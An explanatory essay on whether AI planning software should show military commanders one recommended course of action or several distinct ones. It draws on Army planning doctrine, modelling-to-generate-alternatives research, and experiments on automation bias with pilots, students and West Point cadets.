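# Showing commanders several distinct plans instead of one recommendation in AI-assisted military planning

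## What is a course of action, and what does planning software do with it?

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for a military mission. It outlines which units do what, where, when and why. The staff normally prepares a handful of COAs, and the commander chooses from them. Software can now do part of that preparation, and some programs produce many candidate plans in minutes. Their designers have to decide whether to show the commander one recommended plan or a small set of good plans that differ in substance.

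The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, defines a course of action (COA) as "a broad potential solution to an identified problem". The staff records it as a map sketch and a written statement, which together give each subordinate unit a task, place, time and purpose. The operation order later adds the detail that troops need.

Suppose a brigade has to take a town on the far bank of a river. One course of action sends the main attack over the bridge north of the town at dawn, while a smaller force creates a distraction to the south. Another sends infantry across by boat at night, well downstream, to cut the road behind the town before the assault on it begins. Either might work, but they put different units at risk, need different equipment, and leave the commander with different options if the enemy does something unexpected.

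### From a mission to a chosen plan

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP), which has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and production of the order. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) calls the MDMP the primary planning process for division staffs.

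In mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, what the enemy and terrain allow, and which of its supposed facts are assumptions. It also sets the criteria for comparing plans later. The U.S. Army wants this done early to reduce bias, since a staff that already had a favourite plan could choose criteria to suit it. Each criterion needs a unit of measure and a benchmark. One example in the guide is casualties over the whole operation, with any figure below 136 counted as an advantage.

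Planners start developing a COA with a rough comparison of friendly and enemy units two levels below their own, checking the ratios against historical minimums, such as three to one for a deliberate attack. They then choose the decisive operation, the action that directly accomplishes the mission, and build the supporting actions around it. If the commander wants several COAs, the staff can split into teams, one per plan, or work on every plan together. Separate teams finish sooner but don't know what the others are doing. Working together can take much longer, but it brings the whole staff's expertise to each plan. When the staff briefs the results, the commander may drop some plans, reject them all, or make a new one from parts of several.

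COA analysis is better known as wargaming. The staff plays a COA through against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous plan, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. It usually records the result in a table with time along the top and functions such as manoeuvre and logistics down the side. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's 2015 handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, says planners should not defend a COA just because they wrote it, or compare COAs with one another during the game. Wargaming is slow, and *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) estimates that it takes two to eight hours for a team of three or four. According to Harrell, observers at division exercises typically see staffs go from developing plans to targeting without a wargame.

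Staffs often compare the plans with a decision matrix. They rank the plans on each criterion, with 1 as the best, multiply each rank by the criterion's weight and add up the results. The plan with the lowest total wins. Suppose plan A has fewer expected casualties and plan B advances faster. Without weights, each has one first place and one second place, for a total of 3. If casualties count double, A scores 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and B scores 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, so A wins. If speed counts double instead, the totals swap. The result therefore depends entirely on the weights, which the staff proposes and the commander can change. Ranks also hide the size of the difference between plans, since the plan with fewer casualties gets a 1 whether it saves two lives or two hundred.

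The staff then recommends one plan, and the commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The textbook process therefore ends in a recommendation, as does software that shows a single answer, but in the textbook process the commander has already seen the other plans and can still consider them when the recommendation arrives.

When time is severely limited, the U.S. Army lets a commander direct the staff to develop only one COA, often an intuitive one based on the commander's experience. Harrell estimates that a properly staffed planning cell needs about two days for the full planning process and considers running it daily unrealistic, especially with multiple COAs. Alternative COAs are among the first things a hurried headquarters drops, which is much of the appeal of software that can produce them quickly.

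### The five tests

The staff screens each COA against five tests before analyzing it. The failures in the last column are invented examples based on the river town above.

| Test | Question | How a plan could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the unit do it with the time, space and resources available? | It needs three bridging companies and the brigade has one |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and the risk? | It takes the town but wrecks the brigade |
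| Suitable | Does it solve the problem within the commander's intent, legally and ethically? | It levels a town that the commander wants intact |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other plans? | It is the same dawn attack, 300 metres upstream |
| Complete | Does it cover the job from start to finish? | It gets troops across and forgets their ammunition |

The questions combine the 2020 U.S. Army guide with the Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook. The Army's governing manual, Field Manual 5-0, has a newer edition, which Harrell dates to November 2024. The wording in that edition may differ. The U.S. Marine Corps uses the same five words to screen plans, as the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* shows.

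"Distinguishable" is the only one of these criteria that requires comparing plans. A planner can judge whether a plan is feasible or complete by looking at that plan alone. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists the kinds of difference that count. They include the scheme of manoeuvre, the phasing, the use of reserves and how the commander groups the units, but not a one-hour change in start time.

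The test presumably exists because a staff with a favourite plan, told to bring three, can write the favourite three times with small changes. The commander then hears three briefings but has only one idea to consider. The wargames also reveal less, because each one tests the same assumptions. If all three plans need the northern bridge to be standing, for example, all three fail if it is destroyed.

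A staff can also cheat in the opposite direction, by developing one good COA among several "throwaway" ones, which the handbook warns against. Throwaway plans can be very different from the good one, so the other four tests have to rule them out. Those tests will miss some, because a plan can be feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete and still be one that no sensible commander would pick. A real choice therefore requires every plan to be good enough and the plans to be different enough from each other. Software designers need numbers for both. A quality floor is the lowest score a plan may have and still enter the option set, the group of plans that the software shows for one decision. A diversity measure scores how different two plans, or all the plans in a set, are from each other.

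### How much the software decides

A decision support system is software that informs or advises the person who makes the decision. It can be used at different steps of planning. CADET, built by Kott and colleagues, starts from a COA that the commander has already sketched. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, it expands the sketch into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions and wargames it. The user then corrects the result. Other programs generate the COAs themselves, so the choice of how many to show the commander matters more.

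Engineers have a standard way of describing the division of labour. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version that most researchers now use in 2000. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
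3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
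10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Showing a commander several distinct plans is level 3, and showing one recommendation is level 4. At both levels the commander decides, and nothing happens without an order. Software that sent out the orders as soon as the commander clicked "approve" would be at level 5. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes the commander's job from comparing plans to accepting the recommendation, rejecting it or working out an alternative unaided.

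The scale counts alternatives but ignores how much they differ. A program that displays three near-copies of its top-ranked plan is formally at level 3 but in practice at level 4. The scale also has no level for the common compromise of showing three plans with a star next to one of them.

### Misplaced trust, misplaced distrust and brittle software

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the software recommends attacking over the northern bridge, and the staff adopts the plan even though an engineer's report on the same desk puts the bridge's limit well below the weight of a tank. The staff makes an error of omission when it misses something because the software didn't flag it. For example, the software marks known enemy positions on the map but marks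 nothing in the wood beside the road, so nobody opens the drone footage that shows guns there.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse error: a person rejects automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than their own judgement. For example, a commander's software may have predicted march times better than the staff all year. The commander may still reject its latest estimate because the software was once badly wrong about a convoy, and use the staff's worse estimate instead.

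An observer cannot easily tell these faults from good judgment. A commander who takes the recommended plan may be deferring blindly or may have checked it and found it right. Observers cannot use the agreement rate (how often people's choices match the system's recommendation) to distinguish the two without also knowing how good the recommendations were.

Planning software is brittle when its output turns poor because its model leaves out something that matters. If the terrain data predate a week of heavy rain, the top-scoring plan may run through a ford that is now two metres deep, and nothing in the score would reveal the problem. Software can also have more basic gaps than stale data. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military users, and found it lacking in computation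 and geospatial reasoning, which planners constantly need when moving units across a map.

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

AI-enabled planning platforms are in service. NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for the alliance's operations, according to its procurement agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). American combatant commands were already using Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's own statement, the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), reports that the alliance's version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June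 2026 and that NATO has accredited it for its classified network. More than 50 applications were added to the system during 2025, according to its task force director, quoted in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

In a release that DefenseScoop quoted, NATO listed "battlespace awareness and planning" among Maven's purposes. The concrete uses in the Joint Warfare Centre statement are connecting command systems and, in a 2026 exercise, automating the script and the opposing force's responses. The statement doesn't mention generating or ranking COAs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that commanders are using Maven to choose among machine-made plans.

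Publicly known work closer to the planning process itself is still experimental. In *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College describe using large language models to wargame COAs. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports another test at the college, which compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents, for the mission analysis step only. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) still describes COA-GPT, a system that writes several COAs, as experimental. The Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls its true effect on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored".

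## What can go wrong when the software shows only its best plan?

Every planning model leaves something out, and if a missing factor would change the ranking, the software's top-scoring plan may not be the best one. A user who sees only that plan can accept or reject it but has no other plan to compare it with.

### Why the best plan in the model may be a poor plan

The argument comes from civil engineering. Around 1980, Downey Brill, Lewis Hopkins and others at the University of Illinois were using optimisation models to plan sewage systems, floodplains and land use. Such a model describes the possible plans in equations, and a computer searches for the plan that costs the least or does best on some other objective.

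*Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems* (Hopkins, Brill and Wong, 1981) describes many planning problems as "ill-defined". The models are incomplete, and people struggle to say how much of one goal they would give up for another. Nobody knows the full range of possible plans, and sometimes no exact solution method exists. People's understanding of the problem also changes as they look at possible solutions. A commander might not think about evacuating the wounded until they see a plan that sends ambulances and ammunition trucks down the same narrow road in opposite directions.

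Adding the missing considerations to the model only partly solves the problem. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) point out in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that some issues are qualitative, some are unknown and some have not been revealed by decision makers. For example, a commander who privately doubts that one battalion can manage a night crossing may never enter that doubt into the planning software.

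Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, say that a model's optimal solution is unlikely to be the best solution to the real problem. That seems fair for a regional sewage system with many conflicting objectives, and probably for a brigade attack, but it is too strong for finding the shortest road between two towns on an accurate map.

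A small omission from a model can hide a much better plan. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by electricity grid researchers Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, gives a toy example in which the possible solutions are the points in a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (99, 100) and (100, 1). The model maximizes the first number, so it returns (100, 1). Suppose the second number also matters, but nobody put it in the model. At (99, 100), the first number is only 1% lower and the second is a hundred times as high, but someone shown only the optimum would never learn that this solution exists.

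If the corner at (99, 100) moves to (100, 100), every point on the triangle's right-hand side scores 100 on the first number, including the points with the worst and best second numbers, and the computer picks one arbitrarily. A shift that small could come from using a different data source. Viens and colleagues built the example to make their point, and few real plans will offer a hundredfold gain on one number for a 1% loss on the other.

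*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) also notes that the differences between near-best solutions can be considerably smaller than the uncertainty in the problem itself. Suppose one plan has 118 expected casualties and another has 121, and the estimates could easily be off by 30. If the software shows only the first plan, the commander cannot know that the two were practically tied.

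Scoring plans on several objectives helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Software of this kind usually looks for the Pareto front, the plans that no other plan matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Imagine three ways to take the river town:

| Plan | Hours to take the town | Expected casualties | Needs the northern bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| B | 14 | 25 | Yes |
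| C | 15 | 28 | No |

If the model counts only hours and casualties, A and B are on the Pareto front and C is not, because B is faster than C and has fewer casualties. A commander who suspects that the enemy will blow up the bridge would want C, but a display of the front leaves it out. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that because the multiobjective models of the time omitted some considerations, the best plan might lie in the region they treated as inferior.

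Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people need to see plans that differ in ways they know something about. An engineer who knows the riverbed can't use that knowledge to choose among three plans that all cross at the same spot. The Illinois group therefore proposed modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which uses the model to find a few plans that score nearly as well as the best one but differ as much as possible from it and from each other. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) later offered experimental evidence that people do better with a few different plans than with a set of similar ones. Whether they do better with several plans than with one is a separate question.

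Energy modellers still use the method for much the same reason. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) recommends it for finding near-best solutions that may do better on uncertain or conflicting objectives. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) notes that exploring near-best plans makes it more likely that some will serve goals missing from the model, but doesn't guarantee that the plans shown reflect what the people affected care about.

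### The option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, support a similar design on ethical grounds. They oppose handing military decisions to AI, but they think it could do a lot of good as an "option generator" that processes data faster than a staff can and proposes several courses of action, with the pros and cons of each where time allows. People would then choose among them.

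They say the systems "must be programmed never to provide only one potential course of action", with no exception for cases where one plan looks much better than the rest. They think people will treat a lone option as authoritative and defer to it, even when the decision is formally theirs. The design of the screen adds to the pressure, since a commander who rejects the only plan loses time running the software again or planning by hand. Someone with a real but vague doubt may well decide that it isn't worth the delay.

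French and Lindsay also worry about responsibility. They imagine a system that gives troops a single targeting option. Everyone assumes the option complies with the laws of war, and innocent people die. Investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible. If the troops had chosen from several options, they would find it harder to claim that the computer had decided. But whoever built the system would still have determined which options they saw, so a longer list returns only some of the responsibility to the troops.

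The proposal also addresses problems that computers don't cause. Under the stress of combat, people can get tunnel vision and solve the immediate problem in a way that harms the wider mission. They can believe they have only two choices when they have more, and the amount of information can overwhelm them. French and Lindsay think a quick list of workable options would help with all of this, provided that people still interpret the law and the rules of engagement themselves and stay free to refuse something that is legal but wrong. They also expect practice in making decisions to protect ethical skill.

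Some of their own examples of an "option generator" offer less choice than the name suggests. In one, the system detects likely civilians and reminds troops that the current rules prohibit firing unless fired upon. They compare this to a variation on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a dissenting voice could lead people to stop obeying an authority's harmful orders. Such a reminder is hard to object to, but it removes an option. This suggests that "option generator" means a broader kind of adviser that sometimes adds options and sometimes removes them.

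French and Lindsay don't test their proposal. The evidence they cite on deference is about automated aids in general, and none of it compares showing one recommended plan with showing several.

### How much can extra plans help?

Suppose the software scores river crossings on time and casualties but has no data on whether the far bank is firm enough for vehicles. Suppose also that any given plan has a 0.6 chance of crossing where the bank is firm enough. If the software shows only one plan, the commander has a 0.6 chance of seeing a plan that works.

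Now suppose that the software shows three plans with different crossing points, and that the state of each bank is independent of the others. All three plans fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one passes with probability 0.936. If all three plans cross at the same point, they pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes is then still 0.6, and the commander has spent time reading two more plans without improving it.

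The commander also has to pick a plan that passes. If the chance of doing so when the set contains one is *s*, the commander ends up with a working plan with probability 0.936 × *s*. This is higher than 0.6 only if *s* is more than 0.6 ÷ 0.936, or about 64%.

A commander who chose at random would meet that bar. Each plan has a 0.6 chance of working, so a random choice would work 60% of the time, which is 64% of the cases in which a working plan is available. A commander who knows even a little about riverbanks will do better.

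Extra plans are more useful to a commander who knows a lot. A commander who can spot every soft bank will reject a single plan 40% of the time and be left with none. Given three independent plans, the same commander will reject all three only 6.4% of the time.

Real sets of plans will usually do worse than this. The same rain fell on all three banks, so the plans are not fully independent, and the true figure is between 0.6 and 0.936. The software's top plan may also be the one most likely to pass the missing test. If it has a 0.6 chance of passing and the two alternatives have 0.4 each, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.856. To beat the top plan alone, the commander then has to pick a working plan in more than about 70% of the cases where there is one. Picking at random gives a working plan only 47% of the time overall, so a commander with no relevant knowledge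 should take the recommendation.

Each additional plan also helps less than the one before, while the total reading time keeps growing. In the independent case, the chance of having a working plan rises from 0.6 to 0.84 with the second plan, to 0.936 with the third and to 0.974 with the fourth. Hopkins and colleagues also wanted small sets, arguing that a human analyst can cope with only a few alternatives.

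### Thirty pilots and a bad suggestion

An experiment from the early 1990s gives some idea of how people respond when a computer's only suggestion is bad. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 professional airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session lasted three hours, about half of which was training on the software.

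All the pilots could display weather on a map and compare up to four routes on fuel, time and distance. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software:

- **Sketching only:** The pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer filled in details such as altitude and fuel.
- **Route on request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
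- **Automatic suggestion:** The computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, using limits of no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could still use both of the other tools.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Case and choice (pilots out of 10) | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
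| 2. Took the less efficient southern route | 4 | at most 1 | 0 |
| 3. Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Took a route like the computer's northern one | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Most of those who could get a route from the computer took it, while six of the ten who had to sketch their own stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the pilots worked. Those who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where it turned south, right beside the forecast storm, and that made them wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. The others mostly looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both the computer's route and the more cautious ones were acceptable, so the difference in how the pilots thought didn't lead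 to a serious mistake.

The key test was Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered across the region. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and with limits of no turbulence and no rain it suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells. Those cells could have grown and merged, and the route passed very close to the forecast position of an intense one. A western route was better, but the computer would suggest it only if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain. The researchers used real weather data, but they picked this case because the automatic suggestion was poor.

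Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion took the eastern route, compared with three who could request a route and one who could only sketch. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer NASA version of the study, says that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. This compares four pilots with one, and Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Layton and colleagues also write that the design could "induce" 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same route with no suggestion.

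Recordings of the pilots thinking aloud suggest that they did not blindly accept the software's recommendation. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. At least three of the four who took the bad route must therefore have examined another route in detail.

Several pilots in that group made the same mistake. They noted the computer's eastern suggestion and then came up with a western route of their own, but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the computer's suggestion and showed no sign of considering what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

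This complicates the argument for showing several plans, because these pilots had a second plan in front of them and still made a mistake. They required the western route to pass an inspection but accepted the eastern one by default. They might have inspected both equally if the software had shown both from the start and recommended neither, but the experiment didn't include such a display.

Layton and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the computer finds the best route of each kind, for example one north of a storm and one south of it, and the pilot compares them. They expect that having to choose would make pilots look at the weather data again, but they call this speculation. They also warn that users may fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one it didn't offer, or fail to notice that one of its routes is poor.

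The fixed order of the cases is another reason for caution. By Case 3, the automatic group had already seen two reasonable suggestions from the computer, which may have led them to trust the third more than they should have. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) later reported on tests of the three designs with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, as well as the 30 pilots. It found that a computer's suggestion that arrives early in people's thinking can affect how they assess the situation itself, as well as how they judge the alternatives.

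In Case 4, pilots had to route a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans around an isolated storm. Going north was quicker, but the storm was drifting that way. Going south used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, and many thought the extra safety was worth the added fuel and time. Layton and colleagues could find no objective way to say who was right. A program that shows only the northern route in effect sets how much risk to accept, which in a military operation is the commander's decision.

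### When one recommendation is better

The same experiment also gives good evidence for letting the computer recommend a route. In Case 2, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of the storm, into headwinds. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion went north. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and burned 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another sketched the same poor eastern route that the computer favoured, because he chose each leg separately and never compared whole routes. Layton and colleagues reject the idea that making people do more of the work is enough to prevent bad plans.

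Single suggestions have also worked well in practice. In mid-2020, Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, a program that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, and the airline then licensed the software. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* explains that dispatchers used to choose a ready-made route when they didn't have time to build a custom one. The software gives them a custom route, and they decide case by case whether to use it.

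The dispatchers turned down about two thirds of the suggestions, so they weren't approving them automatically. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they turned down the right ones. They were also planning their own route when each suggestion arrived, so they had something to compare it with. That put them in a much better position than a commander whose only plan is a machine-made one.

The river calculation also shows when a single recommendation is better. Suppose the software has a long record of good results and its top plan has a 0.95 chance of passing whatever test the model omits, while two alternatives have a 0.7 chance each. Showing all three raises the chance that at least one passes to 0.9955, but the commander now has to pick a passing plan more than 95% of the time to do better than always taking the top one. Choosing at random would give a passing plan only 78% of the time.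 An overconfident commander could do much worse than the top plan, and even a very good one could improve on it by less than five percentage points.

Speed is the other argument for a single plan, but computing time is no longer much of a reason to show only one. CADET could expand and wargame three sketched plans in about a minute. In civil aviation, Skywise (2026), which sells flight-planning software, reports that automating the heavy computation cut planning times in a test with Kalitta Air on a flight from Brussels to Cincinnati. People still need time to read and compare the plans, and a unit under fire may not have it.

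French and Lindsay doubt that faster decisions are always better. They note that critics of the idea think it fits settings such as air-to-air combat but not urban fighting, where many levels of command decide at once and a quick bad decision can be worse than a slow good one. French and Lindsay take more seriously the claim that a computer can weigh more factors than a person can. That is a reason to trust a particular system's top plan only if someone has shown that the claim is true of that system. An airline can check suggested routes against a steady stream of completed flights. An army can run exercises and simulations, but it rarely gets to carry out the same attack twice, and the enemy will try to do something the model left out.

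## How prone are military users to accept or ignore a machine's advice?

Experimenters usually study reliance on machines by giving people one piece of advice at a time, making some of it wrong, and counting how often people follow it. This works well for measuring automation bias and algorithm aversion because the experimenter knows the right answer, but it differs greatly from a commander's choice among plans. None of the experiments below gave military users several machine-made plans to choose from, and most asked questions with a clear right answer, such as whether an aircraft was friendly. Only one used military participants, who were cadets.

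### Students at a simulated cockpit

The best-known numbers on automation bias come from an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran in the late 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes a desktop flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

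Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97%. (One passage of Skitka's report gives 65% for the first group, but the average of 2.44 missed events out of six works out at 59%.) The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have found the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

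They did this even though they thought the aid made mistakes. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Students who rated the aid lower made fewer errors, but believing it was fallible was not enough to get most students to check it.

The aid still helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those who didn't, because it was usually right and they noticed the events it announced sooner. The 59% figure is incomplete without these scores, since an aid can introduce new kinds of mistake while reducing the total.

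French and Lindsay also describe a 1992 study by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, in which flight crews dealt with an engine fire in a NASA simulator. An electronic checklist suggested shutting down engine 1, while the engine instruments showed that engine 2 was more badly damaged. Three quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. Audio recordings showed that crews with the electronic version discussed much less information before they acted. The study had too few crews to measure the gap precisely, but the recordings suggest that crews made the mistake because the recommendation cut short their search for evidence.

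### Nine thousand people and some unfamiliar aircraft

Button-pressing experiments with students in the 1990s are weak evidence of how people treat AI in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger test for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

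Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" offered an identification after each first answer, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

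People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on their background with the technology, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a statistical model, they estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a little more 25%, and those with the most 16%. They connect this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people trust it about the right amount.

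The data do show the curve, but that interpretation goes too far. Changing an answer is not an error in itself, since the advice may be right, so a rate of 25% could include more good corrections than a rate of 16%. The top end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. A separate analysis of how people used the advice provides better support. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background used an algorithm's suggestions more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

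Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. This is roughly sensible, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's next study cast doubt on their earlier defense of using civilians, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to behave differently on a task like this.

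### West Point cadets against the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a small amount of course credit for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under.

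They had two competing predictions. Officers might rely on machines too much, because modern combat rewards speed and because few of them understand AI at a technical level. Or their training might make them more careful than civilians. The main results, with the definitions spelled out, were:

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 23% | 14% |
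| Changed answer after advice (main analysis) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper reports two sets of switching rates, and those in the main analysis are about half those in the summary statistics. It doesn't explain the difference, and it defines switching in only one way, as a final answer that differs from the first. With either set, cadets changed their minds about 60% as often as the public did.

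To separate good changes from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). These percentages understate how easily people were misled, because the totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong, and so include many in which nobody could have made this mistake. A regression limited to wrong advice gives a more useful estimate, that the public switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and cadets 8.3% of the time (4.4% to 12.1%).

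Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference. In the main analysis, the public switched 12.1% of the time when the advice came from an AI and 11.1% when it came from a human analyst. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment seems to have measured how people take advice in general, so "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for the effect.

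Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets' response was reasonable given the information they had, but chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one and cadets gained nothing by listening to it more.

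#### Did they reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report about the same rate of algorithm aversion for the public (45.1%) and cadets (44.4%). They also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. These percentages almost certainly don't measure what the term "algorithm aversion" suggests.

A participant can reject right advice only after giving a wrong first answer. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, and even someone who always guessed would first answer wrongly in only half of those, so true rejections could make up at most about 25% of all rounds. Cadets who did as well as in practice would first answer wrongly about 23% of the time, which lowers the maximum to about 11.5%. A figure of 45% is possible only if it includes people whose first answer was right, who then received the same answer from the AI and kept it.

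If that is how the paper counted, the tie is next to no evidence about aversion, and neither is the finding that aversion was far more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, but the problem looks bigger than that. It is still unclear whether young officers reject good advice from machines. For planning software, that may matter as much as whether they accept bad advice, since a staff that ignores a sound plan gets no benefit from the software.

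#### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting and AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but say they can't prove it. The groups differed in too many other ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of training.

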